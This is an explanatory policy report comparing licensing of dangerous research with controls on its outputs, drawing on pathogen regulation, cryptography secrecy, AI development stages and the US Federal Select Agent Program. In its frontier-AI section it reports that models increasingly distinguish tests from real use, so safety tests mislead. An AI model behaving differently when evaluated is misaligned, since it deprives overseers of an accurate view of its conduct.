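# Licensing dangerous research and regulating how AI is developed

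## What does it mean to regulate the work rather than its results?

Research can be dangerous while it is being done, as when a virus escapes from the laboratory studying it, or afterwards, as when a published method helps someone who wants to start an epidemic. Governments can regulate the outputs of research, such as papers, data and AI models, by limiting what researchers may publish, share or release. They can also regulate the work itself by setting rules on who may do it, at which institutions, by what procedures and with what reporting to the authorities.

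Biological laboratories, nuclear plants and animal research have operated for decades under rules about how the work is done, but AI development mostly has not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, companies' management of AI risks was still largely voluntary at the start of 2026, and only a few legal regimes had begun to make parts of it compulsory.

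### Where a rule can act

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) follows a pathogen project from the idea through planning, funding, buying materials and handling the organism to the scientific findings, and lists possible safeguards for each step. The same can be done for AI, and the table gives an example from each field of what a rule could cover at each step. Not all of these rules exist.

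| Point | Pathogen research | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| People | Background checks on staff with access to a virus | Security clearances for engineers who can copy a model |
| Institutions | Permission for a university to hold the virus | Permission for a company to train large models |
| Projects | Review of one experiment before the grant arrives | Review of one training run before it starts |
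| Procedures | Containment, staff training, accident reports | Tests during training, incident reports |
| Materials and equipment | Virus samples, synthetic DNA, sealed laboratories | Specialised chips and data centres |
| Data | Genome sequences of dangerous strains | Texts on weapons in the training data |
| Publications | Papers and laboratory methods | Papers and training methods |
| Finished products | A vaccine or a modified organism | A model on public release |

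The first five rows are rules on the work, and the last two are rules on outputs. Rules on data can be of either kind. A ban on training a model with virology data restricts the work, while a ban on posting a virus's genome online restricts an output.

### How firmly a rule binds

A licence is official permission to do something that is illegal without it, such as practising medicine, and the authority that issues it can suspend or revoke it. Connecticut generally requires a licence for activity that is potentially hazardous or needs special skill, as the state's Department of Consumer Protection explains in *What is the difference between a license, permit, and registration?* Nebraska has a stricter test, which the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) reproduces. Among other things, the work must be able to harm the public, its practitioners must be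 hard to supervise closely, and it must be possible to define clearly in law where the work begins and ends. Virology with dangerous strains meets this test fairly easily. AI research is harder to define because much of it looks like ordinary software engineering.

Registration requires people to declare an activity. In many American states a building contractor gives the government a name, an address and a list of services, and may then start work without proving competence. A scheme's official name is a poor guide to whether it is registration or licensing. The National Governors Association notes that a "certified nurse aide" in a nursing home holds a licence, because the job is closed to anyone without the certificate. Likewise, American laboratories must "register" to hold a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on a federal danger list, but the authorities can refuse them. *Catching Bugs*,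 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore treats that programme as a precedent for licensing AI at the development stage.

Approval regulation applies to a product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for applying it to AI, defines it as a system in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety. New medicines are the most familiar example. In 1937 an American company checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded a year later by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. Approval regulation also covers the work that leads to the product. The American drug regulator, for example, oversees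 clinical trials from their design onwards.

A funding condition binds only those who take the money, and much of American biosafety relies on such conditions. Of the main federal oversight mechanisms that Batalis lists, only the select agent programme applies whether or not a laboratory receives federal funds.

A voluntary standard has no legal force. For example, the American Association of Medical Assistants awards the title "Certified Medical Assistant", which employers value but the law does not require. The standard American manual of laboratory biosafety is also guidance, though a funder can make following such guidance a condition of a grant. The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, a developer's own written procedure for testing models and choosing safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

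### Three ideas from biology

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or materials could also do serious harm. The science behind the beneficial and harmful uses is often identical. A researcher who alters a virus to learn how it infects cells, perhaps to design a vaccine, uses techniques that someone could also use to make the virus deadlier. Scientific papers add to the problem because they describe protocols and materials in enough detail for other laboratories to repeat the work.

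Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, and regulators care about a dangerous subset. The United States Government (2026) defined this subset in a policy of 20 July 2026, which lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous if it could have significant negative consequences for society and it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Somebody therefore has to predict an experiment's result before it is run. For this reason, the policy includes a broader category of "potential" cases, which covers outcomes that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood but excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

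Biosafety means protecting against accidents with biological agents, such as a failed air filter, while biosecurity means protecting against their theft or misuse, such as when a vial goes missing. A locked door helps with both, but the two aims can conflict. Full public reports of accidents help other laboratories avoid them, but a thief may also learn from the reports which laboratory holds which agents.

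### How a frontier AI model is made

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, start by experimenting. They train small models to test ideas, generate artificial data, and build some models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These estimates have wide margins, and because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Even so, a rule that applies only from the final run onward takes effect after much of the discovery is done.

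Training has two parts. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specification. The weights are worth stealing from early in this process. *Certified Safe* observes that a thief who copies them is in much the same position as a company that paid for the training.

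The developer also tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before release do not reliably predict how models behave after it, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Next, the company's own staff start using the model, often well before the public hears of it. Outsiders know least about this stage. The company then releases the model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, which allows it to withdraw the model later, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

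In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for intervention during development as well as at and after release, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a model in use can fail, and models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. People also disagree about whether a licence should depend on the computing power behind a model or on features of the company.

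### Two invented projects

Suppose a university team wants to know how a poultry virus enters cells. It applies for a federal grant in January and starts laboratory work the following January. That June, one of its altered strains turns out to infect mammalian cells, which the original virus could not do. The team submits a paper ten months later.

A regulator with power over personnel would check laboratory staff before work began. It could bar someone with a record of threats, or withdraw access from someone who became unreliable. But it would learn almost nothing about the experiment from these checks, and a careful, honest scientist can produce a dangerous strain unexpectedly.

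Regulating procedures lets the government intervene earlier. Under the July 2026 policy, which federal agencies have until January 2027 to put into practice, the lead scientist must state in writing, before applying, whether the project could produce any of the listed outcomes. If it could, a university committee of at least five experts helps to analyse the risks, and an independent federal panel then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funder. The panel could advise against the project or press for the use of a weakened strain, roughly a year before the dangerous one would exist. When the unexpected result appears in June, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The process depends heavily on the scientist's candour, though the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no problem. It also depends on federal funding. The United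 States Government only "strongly encouraged" institutions without such funding to follow the policy, and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take further legislation.

A regulator who reviewed research only at publication would first learn of the strain from the manuscript, after the virus had already spent ten months in a freezer. Blocking the paper could stop the method from spreading, but it could not undo a leak from the lab, and the team would still know how to make the virus.

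Suppose an AI company begins experiments in January and finds a better training method by April. It starts the full training run in July. In August the half-trained model becomes able to break into well-defended computer networks, but nobody notices until tests in October. Staff start using the model in November, and the company plans to release it in February.

Checks on people could take effect before January. The regulator would learn from them who can start a large run or copy the weights, which matters a good deal for preventing theft, but would again learn very little about what the model can do. Under the procedures *Certified Safe* proposes, the company would need an authorisation before the July run, with a forecast of the model's abilities and verified security measures, and the regulator would then monitor the training. Tests during the run might reveal the hacking skill in August,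 and the regulator could then halt training or forbid internal use. Much depends on whether the tests are good enough. The rules would not cover the April discovery at all unless they also applied to experiments.

A rule on release would first apply in February, six months after the skill appeared and three months after staff began to use it. A thief could have stolen the weights at any time during those six months. The rule is still stronger here than in the virus case, because a regulator can't make readers forget a published paper, but it can order a company to switch off a released model if the company has kept the weights to itself.

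Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A regulator who waited for a release could not have acted on this research. The companies controlled its results by restricting access to the findings and keeping their methods secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government also acted on the work itself by asking the companies to pause this line of research, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The National Security Agency was also considering regulating who could do the work, by requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

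### What is in dispute

Prior review burdens every project within its scope, including the harmless ones, and reviewers must judge results that do not exist yet, whereas a rule on outputs applies to something people can examine. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, add that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Rules on release have a similar weakness, because frontier abilities become widely available without restrictions in less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. One country's rules of either kind may mostly give defenders more time.

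The choice between regulating the work and regulating its outputs depends on when the harm occurs and whether a regulator can recognise it in advance. Leaks, thefts and misuse inside a company happen before anything is published or released. To the extent that these are the main danger, rules on the work should at least supplement rules on outputs, and very good supervision of the work might even replace limits on publication. If instead most of the harm comes from the spread of results, and reviewers cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one at the start, rules on the work should be used only where rules on outputs fail.

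## Why not simply control what is published and shared?

Rules on what is published and shared place little burden on people whose work is harmless. A reviewer reads a finished paper, may object to a few pages, and leaves the rest of the field alone. But the review happens after the research is done, as in the case of the invented poultry virus, and by then other groups may be close to the same result.

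### The bird flu papers

In the second half of 2011, two teams submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might come to spread between mammals, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta that September.

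The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. The editors were willing to consider leaving the details out if the government found a way to pass them to scientists who needed them, such as those who watch for dangerous changes in wild flu viruses.

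On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to this line of research, but it lasted a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than redacted papers, partly because nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the full text. At the end of March the advisory board read revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted it in late April. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

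The board changed its mind because it judged that the revised papers would not immediately help an attacker and might help governments to spot a dangerous strain in nature. The affair therefore does not prove that redaction can never work, though it suggests that somebody must set up a system for sharing the withheld details in advance. It is better evidence that reviewing research at publication is too late. When the board considered the papers, the viruses were already in freezers on two continents, and it could no longer ask whether anyone should make them. Only the researchers' voluntary halt addressed the risk of an accident. Conditions on federal funding for such experiments came later.

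### Codes that other people also find

American cryptographers had a milder version of this dispute thirty years earlier. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing encryption methods strong enough to worry the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the American government. Its director, Bobby Inman, argued in public that open publication could damage national security. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then brought academics and the agency together in a study group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold something, and an author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee. No author had to submit a paper or accept a request. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government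 had once put a secrecy order on one of his inventions, then withdrawn it after protests.

A voluntary scheme like this covers only authors willing to cooperate, and it does not cover foreign authors at all. The government also tried to restrict encryption through export controls, but these collapsed in the 1990s after a long fight that included court cases over whether computer code is speech.

Even if researchers keep a discovery perfectly secret, others may make it independently. Between 1970 and 1974, staff at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. Its secrecy delayed public knowledge of the ideas by a few years, because academics in California and Massachusetts found them independently and published them from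 1976 onwards.

The value of a few years' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. If engineers need three months to repair a flaw, it makes sense to hide it for that long, even if someone else is sure to find it within a year. If no repair is possible, secrecy only postpones the harm. It also matters how hard a discovery is to repeat. Another mathematician needs time and perhaps computers, whereas another biologist may need a high-containment laboratory and years of measurements.

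### Restricting biological data

That cost makes biological data a promising target for control. AI models for biology learn from records of genes, proteins and experiments. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a small part of those records before AI developers can obtain them. It sorts data into five "biosecurity data levels" according to what a model could learn from the data. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels.

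| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of hosts | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as transmissibility | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
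| 4 | Altered viruses with stronger traits than natural strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access, and a secure computing environment |

Some developers have already left virus data out of their models' training. ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, both did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This is early evidence that the data matter. Bloomfield and colleagues do not want to leave the decision to each developer, because if a model's weights and the missing data are both public, anyone with the skill can train the model on the data its developer left out.

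For levels 3 and 4, the proposal would use secure computing environments like those that hold patient records, such as OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Approved researchers run their programs inside these environments and may take out only results that have passed a check. In a biological version, a model trained on the most hazardous data might also have to stay inside. The medical systems work at scale, but not for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

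NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that they have little chance to appeal. To avoid these problems, Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and an independent body to hear appeals.

Much of this regulates the work itself. The medical environments typically follow a scheme called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Under the proposal, a lead scientist would classify an experiment before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and examine the most worrying experiments itself. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. A looser system seems unlikely to succeed, because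 data that scientists have already emailed to colleagues are about as hard to recover as a published paper.

The proposal faces substantial objections. It covers only new data, so existing public archives would stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision, because they treat laboratory measurements of a virus's behaviour as especially dangerous. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt leaving out pathogen data would do much to limit worrying abilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or easily available data. The WHO also regards sharing pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance.

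*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the idea to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Vaccine companies used such work to choose their candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Levels 3 and 4 would restrict data on how a virus attaches to cells. One version of the proposal, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel that might never have met would have had to judge a virus of unknown importance. An exemption that began automatically whenever a new human disease appeared would avoid the delay, but it would also open the data when they were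 most sensitive.

### Accidents

Restrictions on papers and data would not prevent laboratory accidents, such as a virus escaping through a torn glove. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), argues that debate about AI and biology has neglected this kind of risk, and that most assessments have concentrated on people who intend harm. AI also helps well-meaning people to attempt more ambitious experiments, and some of them will be hobbyists or work in poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff.

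GovAI proposes that users show evidence of biosafety competence before they get access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. This would combine a control on an output, the model, with a rule on how the user's laboratory operates. GovAI also proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses that involve AI, and containment standards for laboratories where machines run the experiments. These standards would include conditions under which an experiment must stop until someone reviews it. Insurers, funders and investors would also take biosafety standards into account.

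The claim that AI will cause more accidents is still a forecast, but it assumes only that more experiments will go wrong if more people do hazardous ones and the newcomers are less well trained. It is harder to judge how much this matters compared with deliberate attacks. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, and some forms of misuse as rarer and often more severe. It does not offer biosafety as a substitute for measures against terrorists or weapons programmes.

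### From GPT-2 to closed laboratories

AI companies have also tried withholding their models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a passage of text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

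By then secrecy protected little, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The delay gave researchers some months to study how to detect machine-written text. The widespread abuse that people had feared did not occur, so nobody can say whether the delay prevented anything.

Leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In December 2025, major developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by academic researchers, down from 58 a year earlier. They were especially secretive about training data and computing. The leading American companies sell access to their strongest models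 without releasing the weights.

They still publish selected research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

Banning the publication of frontier training methods would therefore change little at these companies, which already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, but it would make their mistakes harder for outsiders to notice. Rules on outputs have more effect on developers who publish their weights, because publishing weights is irreversible and a regulator can anticipate it.

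### The encryption findings of 2026

Anthropic was less open about findings on encryption already in use. VandeHei reports that the government and the leading companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were advancing faster than expected in the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

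On 30 November Anthropic published results that its AI had found about lattices, mathematical structures that underlie much of the new "post-quantum" encryption. A few days later, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. On 2 December the NSA nevertheless urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Its alarm came from the companies' unpublished work on older encryption, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

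Faisal also recounts the New York Times report of 3 December that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei could not tell whether every company complied, but two people told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, in a story The Jerusalem Post carried on 7 December. They said Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

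Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said that, besides keeping the findings secret, they had tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards on internal models restrict the research itself, because they limit what a company's own staff can do with systems that no customer has seen.

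Reuters' sources described further rules that the NSA was considering. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

| Measure | Origin | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI research on cryptography | NSA request | The work as a whole |
| Small team that coordinates with the NSA | NSA request | People |
| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography research | NSA proposal | People |
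| First look for the NSA at significant findings | NSA proposal | Outputs |
| Limits on what commercial users can do with a model | NSA proposal; the companies are adding limits of their own | Outputs |
| Secrecy about findings and methods | The companies, in consultation with the government | Outputs |

Giving the agency a first look at findings resembles the 1981 review scheme, although the agency might now see a result before anyone had drafted a paper. The measures aimed at people are a larger departure. They respond to the danger of theft, which secrecy about results does not remove. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. If fewer people have access, there are fewer accounts to hack and fewer employees to bribe. Governments often require clearances for private employees on sensitive state contracts, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical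 science. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's authority here and said on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case because the state has a strong interest in it.

Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing the research. People trust an encryption method because experts have attacked it for years without success, so if friendly researchers stop attacking it, they leave weaknesses for somebody else to find. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products,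 but her argument does not depend on it.

Recent events partly support her. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said that they found the same ones. Her case is also stronger for mathematics than for virology. A proof cannot escape from a laboratory and infect people, as a virus can. The replacement for the weak encryption also already exists, so it is useful to know which systems to replace first.

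Controlling publication assumes that the companies can keep their findings from being stolen, whereas an attack that nobody has worked out cannot be stolen. If a hostile state is years behind in the mathematics but can break into an AI company's network, research at that company may help the state more than it helps defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Any organisation that takes longer would remain exposed to a stolen attack.

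## How does an American laboratory get permission to hold dangerous pathogens?

The United States controls who may hold dangerous pathogens through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. A laboratory needs a certificate from the program before it may possess, use or transfer any agent on a federal list, whoever pays for the research. Holding a listed agent without a certificate is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

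Congress built the programme in response to two incidents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection in Maryland. A 1996 law required laboratories to register before sending or receiving such agents, but those that only kept them did not have to tell anyone. Then, in the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The government had no complete record of who held anthrax. Congress quickly barred certain groups of people from possessing select agents, and in June 2002 it extended registration to possession and use. CDC and the Department of Agriculture issued interim rules that December, as the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) recounts. They amended the rules in November 2003 to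 allow provisional certificates and issued the final version in March 2005.

### What is on the list

In August 2026, the health department's list had 36 entries for agents that threaten people, such as Ebola virus, smallpox and ricin, according to *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Another eight entries covered agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax and Nipah virus. The Department of Agriculture lists other animal and plant diseases, such as foot-and-mouth.

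Congress told the health department to consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether treatments or vaccines exist when deciding which agents to list, and to review the list at least every two years. Three species of *Brucella* bacteria came off the list in January 2025. Institutions had registered with CDC for these species more often than for any other agent, so the number of registered institutions may have fallen since.

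The rules apply equally to listed agents, their genetically modified forms, and any DNA or RNA that someone could use to produce an infectious listed virus. They do not cover dead organisms or small amounts of some toxins. Each lead scientist may keep up to a gram of ricin, or a milligram of botulinum toxin, without registering. A laboratory can also ask the department to exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption lapses if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

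### One university applies

Suppose a private university wants to develop a vaccine against Q fever, which people usually catch from sheep, goats and cattle. The bacterium that causes it, *Coxiella burnetii*, is on the list but not among the most tightly guarded agents.

The university must first choose a responsible official, who answers to the regulator for its compliance. This person must have the authority to act for the university and be physically present on the site. The official must inspect every registered room at least once a year, record any faults and make sure they are corrected. If the official resigns, the university must tell the government immediately and can continue the work only under a replacement the government has approved. Institutions changed their responsible official 46 times in 2024.

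The application names the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they will do. The university also writes three plans:

- The biosafety plan describes the hazards of the organism, the protective equipment, and how staff will disinfect surfaces and dispose of waste.
- The security plan covers locks, keys, visitors, deliveries, computer systems and the inventory of samples.
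- The incident response plan covers theft and accidental release, but also storms, power cuts, bomb threats and violence at work.

Staff must rehearse each plan at least once a year. For the biosafety plan, the university should consider the standard American manual of laboratory biosafety. The programme's inspectors use checklists that draw on the manual, so it is close to legally binding for these laboratories.

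Inspectors then visit to check that the rooms and procedures match the paperwork, and the university gets its certificate only when it has met every requirement. This can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program had 15 applications from new institutions under review in 2024, according to its annual report, and 12 of them had arrived in earlier years. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Two applicants withdrew, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. The report does not separate delays caused by officials from delays caused by applicants who had not finished their buildings or plans.

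A certificate covers one site, particular agents and particular activities, for at most three years. The university must apply for an amendment before it adds a room, starts work with another agent or changes the aims of a project. Officials approved 960 such amendments in 2024, and more than half of them changed the description of existing work. The regulator therefore has fairly current information about what each laboratory is doing, which a one-off permission would not provide.

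Even with its certificate, the university needs officials to authorise each shipment of the bacteria, and each authorisation expires after 30 days. The university must report the parcel's arrival within two business days and alert officials if it is more than 48 hours late.

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered institutions. Universities and colleges made up 36% of them, state and local government bodies 29%, companies 17%, federal bodies 13% and private non-profit organisations 5%. Only eight institutions had approval to work at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment.

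### Checks on people

Everyone who can get hold of an agent needs individual approval, including a technician who has a key to the freezer but never opens it. A cleaner or electrician without approval must be escorted continuously whenever the agents are within reach.

Each applicant sends personal details to the FBI, whose Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records. Because this university is private, the FBI also checks the institution and the managers in charge of its select agent work. Public universities are exempt from these additional checks. An approval lasts up to three years.

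The law sets out nine grounds on which the government must refuse access. The table shows how many people it refused on each ground in 2024.

| Ground for refusal | People refused |
|---|---|
| Being in the United States illegally | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful use of a controlled drug | 3 |
| Indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
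| Formal finding of mental incapacity or dangerousness, or commitment to a mental institution | 1 |
| Being a fugitive from justice | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge from the American armed forces | 0 |
| Citizenship of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, without permanent residence in the United States, or acting for such a country's government | 0 |
| Belonging to or acting for a terrorist organisation | 0 |

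The government may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation or being a foreign agent. Finally, it may refuse anyone when the health department considers this necessary to protect public health and safety. People who are refused have 180 days to appeal to the department. Four of the 18 people refused in 2024 appealed, and all four lost.

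At the end of that year, 8,902 people held approvals. The government granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, or about 234 for each refusal. Refusals may be rare because unsuitable people do not apply, or because universities turn them away first. They may also be rare because the check misses most unsuitable applicants, since it can only find what is already on record.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's research institute in Maryland, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. He had no criminal convictions. A panel of experts who read his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known of it.

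### Tier 1 agents

In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to pick out the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1, and protect them more heavily. In the order, which the legal reference site CustomsMobile reproduces, he also expressed concern that the cost and complexity of the rules could discourage legitimate research. Tier 1 now includes anthrax, plague, smallpox, botulinum toxin and the Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions had permission for at least one Tier 1 agent.

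Suppose in its second year the university wants to add *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia and can infect someone who inhales only a few bacteria. This is a Tier 1 agent, so the university needs an amendment to its certificate and a lot of building work. The table shows the main differences, with smallpox as the extreme case.

| | Other select agents | Tier 1 agents | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
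| Staff | FBI records check | Also an assessment of suitability, before and during access | Also a Top Secret clearance for unescorted access |
| Barriers | Locked storage, away from public areas | At least three barriers, one of them under constant monitoring | At least four barriers, including a perimeter fence |
| Response to intruders | Procedures in the security plan | Alarms, and guards or police within 15 minutes, or barriers strong enough to hold an intruder until they arrive | Guards on the site at all times |

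The university, not the FBI, assesses suitability through a personnel reliability programme. It must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access to the tularaemia bacteria, and keep checking afterwards that they remain trustworthy and fit for the work. Staff must report anything that might affect their own or a colleague's ability to work safely or guard the bacteria. They also attend a yearly briefing on recognising suspicious behaviour by insiders and join an occupational health programme.

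This identifies problems that don't appear in any database, such as a researcher who has started making threats or who can no longer concentrate after a bereavement. But the federal rules list what the system must include without setting a standard for suitability, so two universities could reach different decisions about the same person. The system also relies on people being willing to report their colleagues and to admit to an illness, even if they might lose their jobs as a result.

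### Experiments that need separate permission

A certificate does not entitle a laboratory to do whatever it likes with an agent. Three kinds of experiment need separate written approval:

- giving an agent resistance to a drug, when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control;
- making DNA with the genes for an extremely potent toxin, one that kills half of the test animals at a dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight;
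- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with the genes that make the 2003 SARS virus virulent, or the reverse.

If the university's team wanted to breed tularaemia bacteria that survive an antibiotic doctors rely on, it would probably need approval under the first heading. It would have to submit its scientific case and wait for a written decision. It would also need approval to keep any bacteria produced by such an experiment.

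Officials received only two requests in 2024 and approved both. The requests involved botulinum toxin, the only toxin on the health department's list potent enough to fall under the second heading. The three headings leave out much of the gain-of-function research that worries people. For example, an experiment to make Nipah virus spread more easily through the air would need registration, because the virus is on the list, and officials would see a description of the project. But it would not need separate approval as a restricted experiment.

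### Inspections and accidents

Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program may arrive without warning and copy any record of the regulated work. They are federal employees, and the programme does not appear to delegate inspections to outside auditors. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some to check new applicants or new rooms and others to examine the parts of a laboratory where violations were most likely. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. It tells a laboratory immediately about any fault that compromises safety or security.

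If an inspector counts 39 vials of *Coxiella* in a freezer where the inventory shows 40, the university must notify the programme and the police immediately, even if the missing vial turns up an hour later. It must also send a full report within seven days and check every sample under the same lead scientist's control. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as not recording that someone had used or destroyed a sample.

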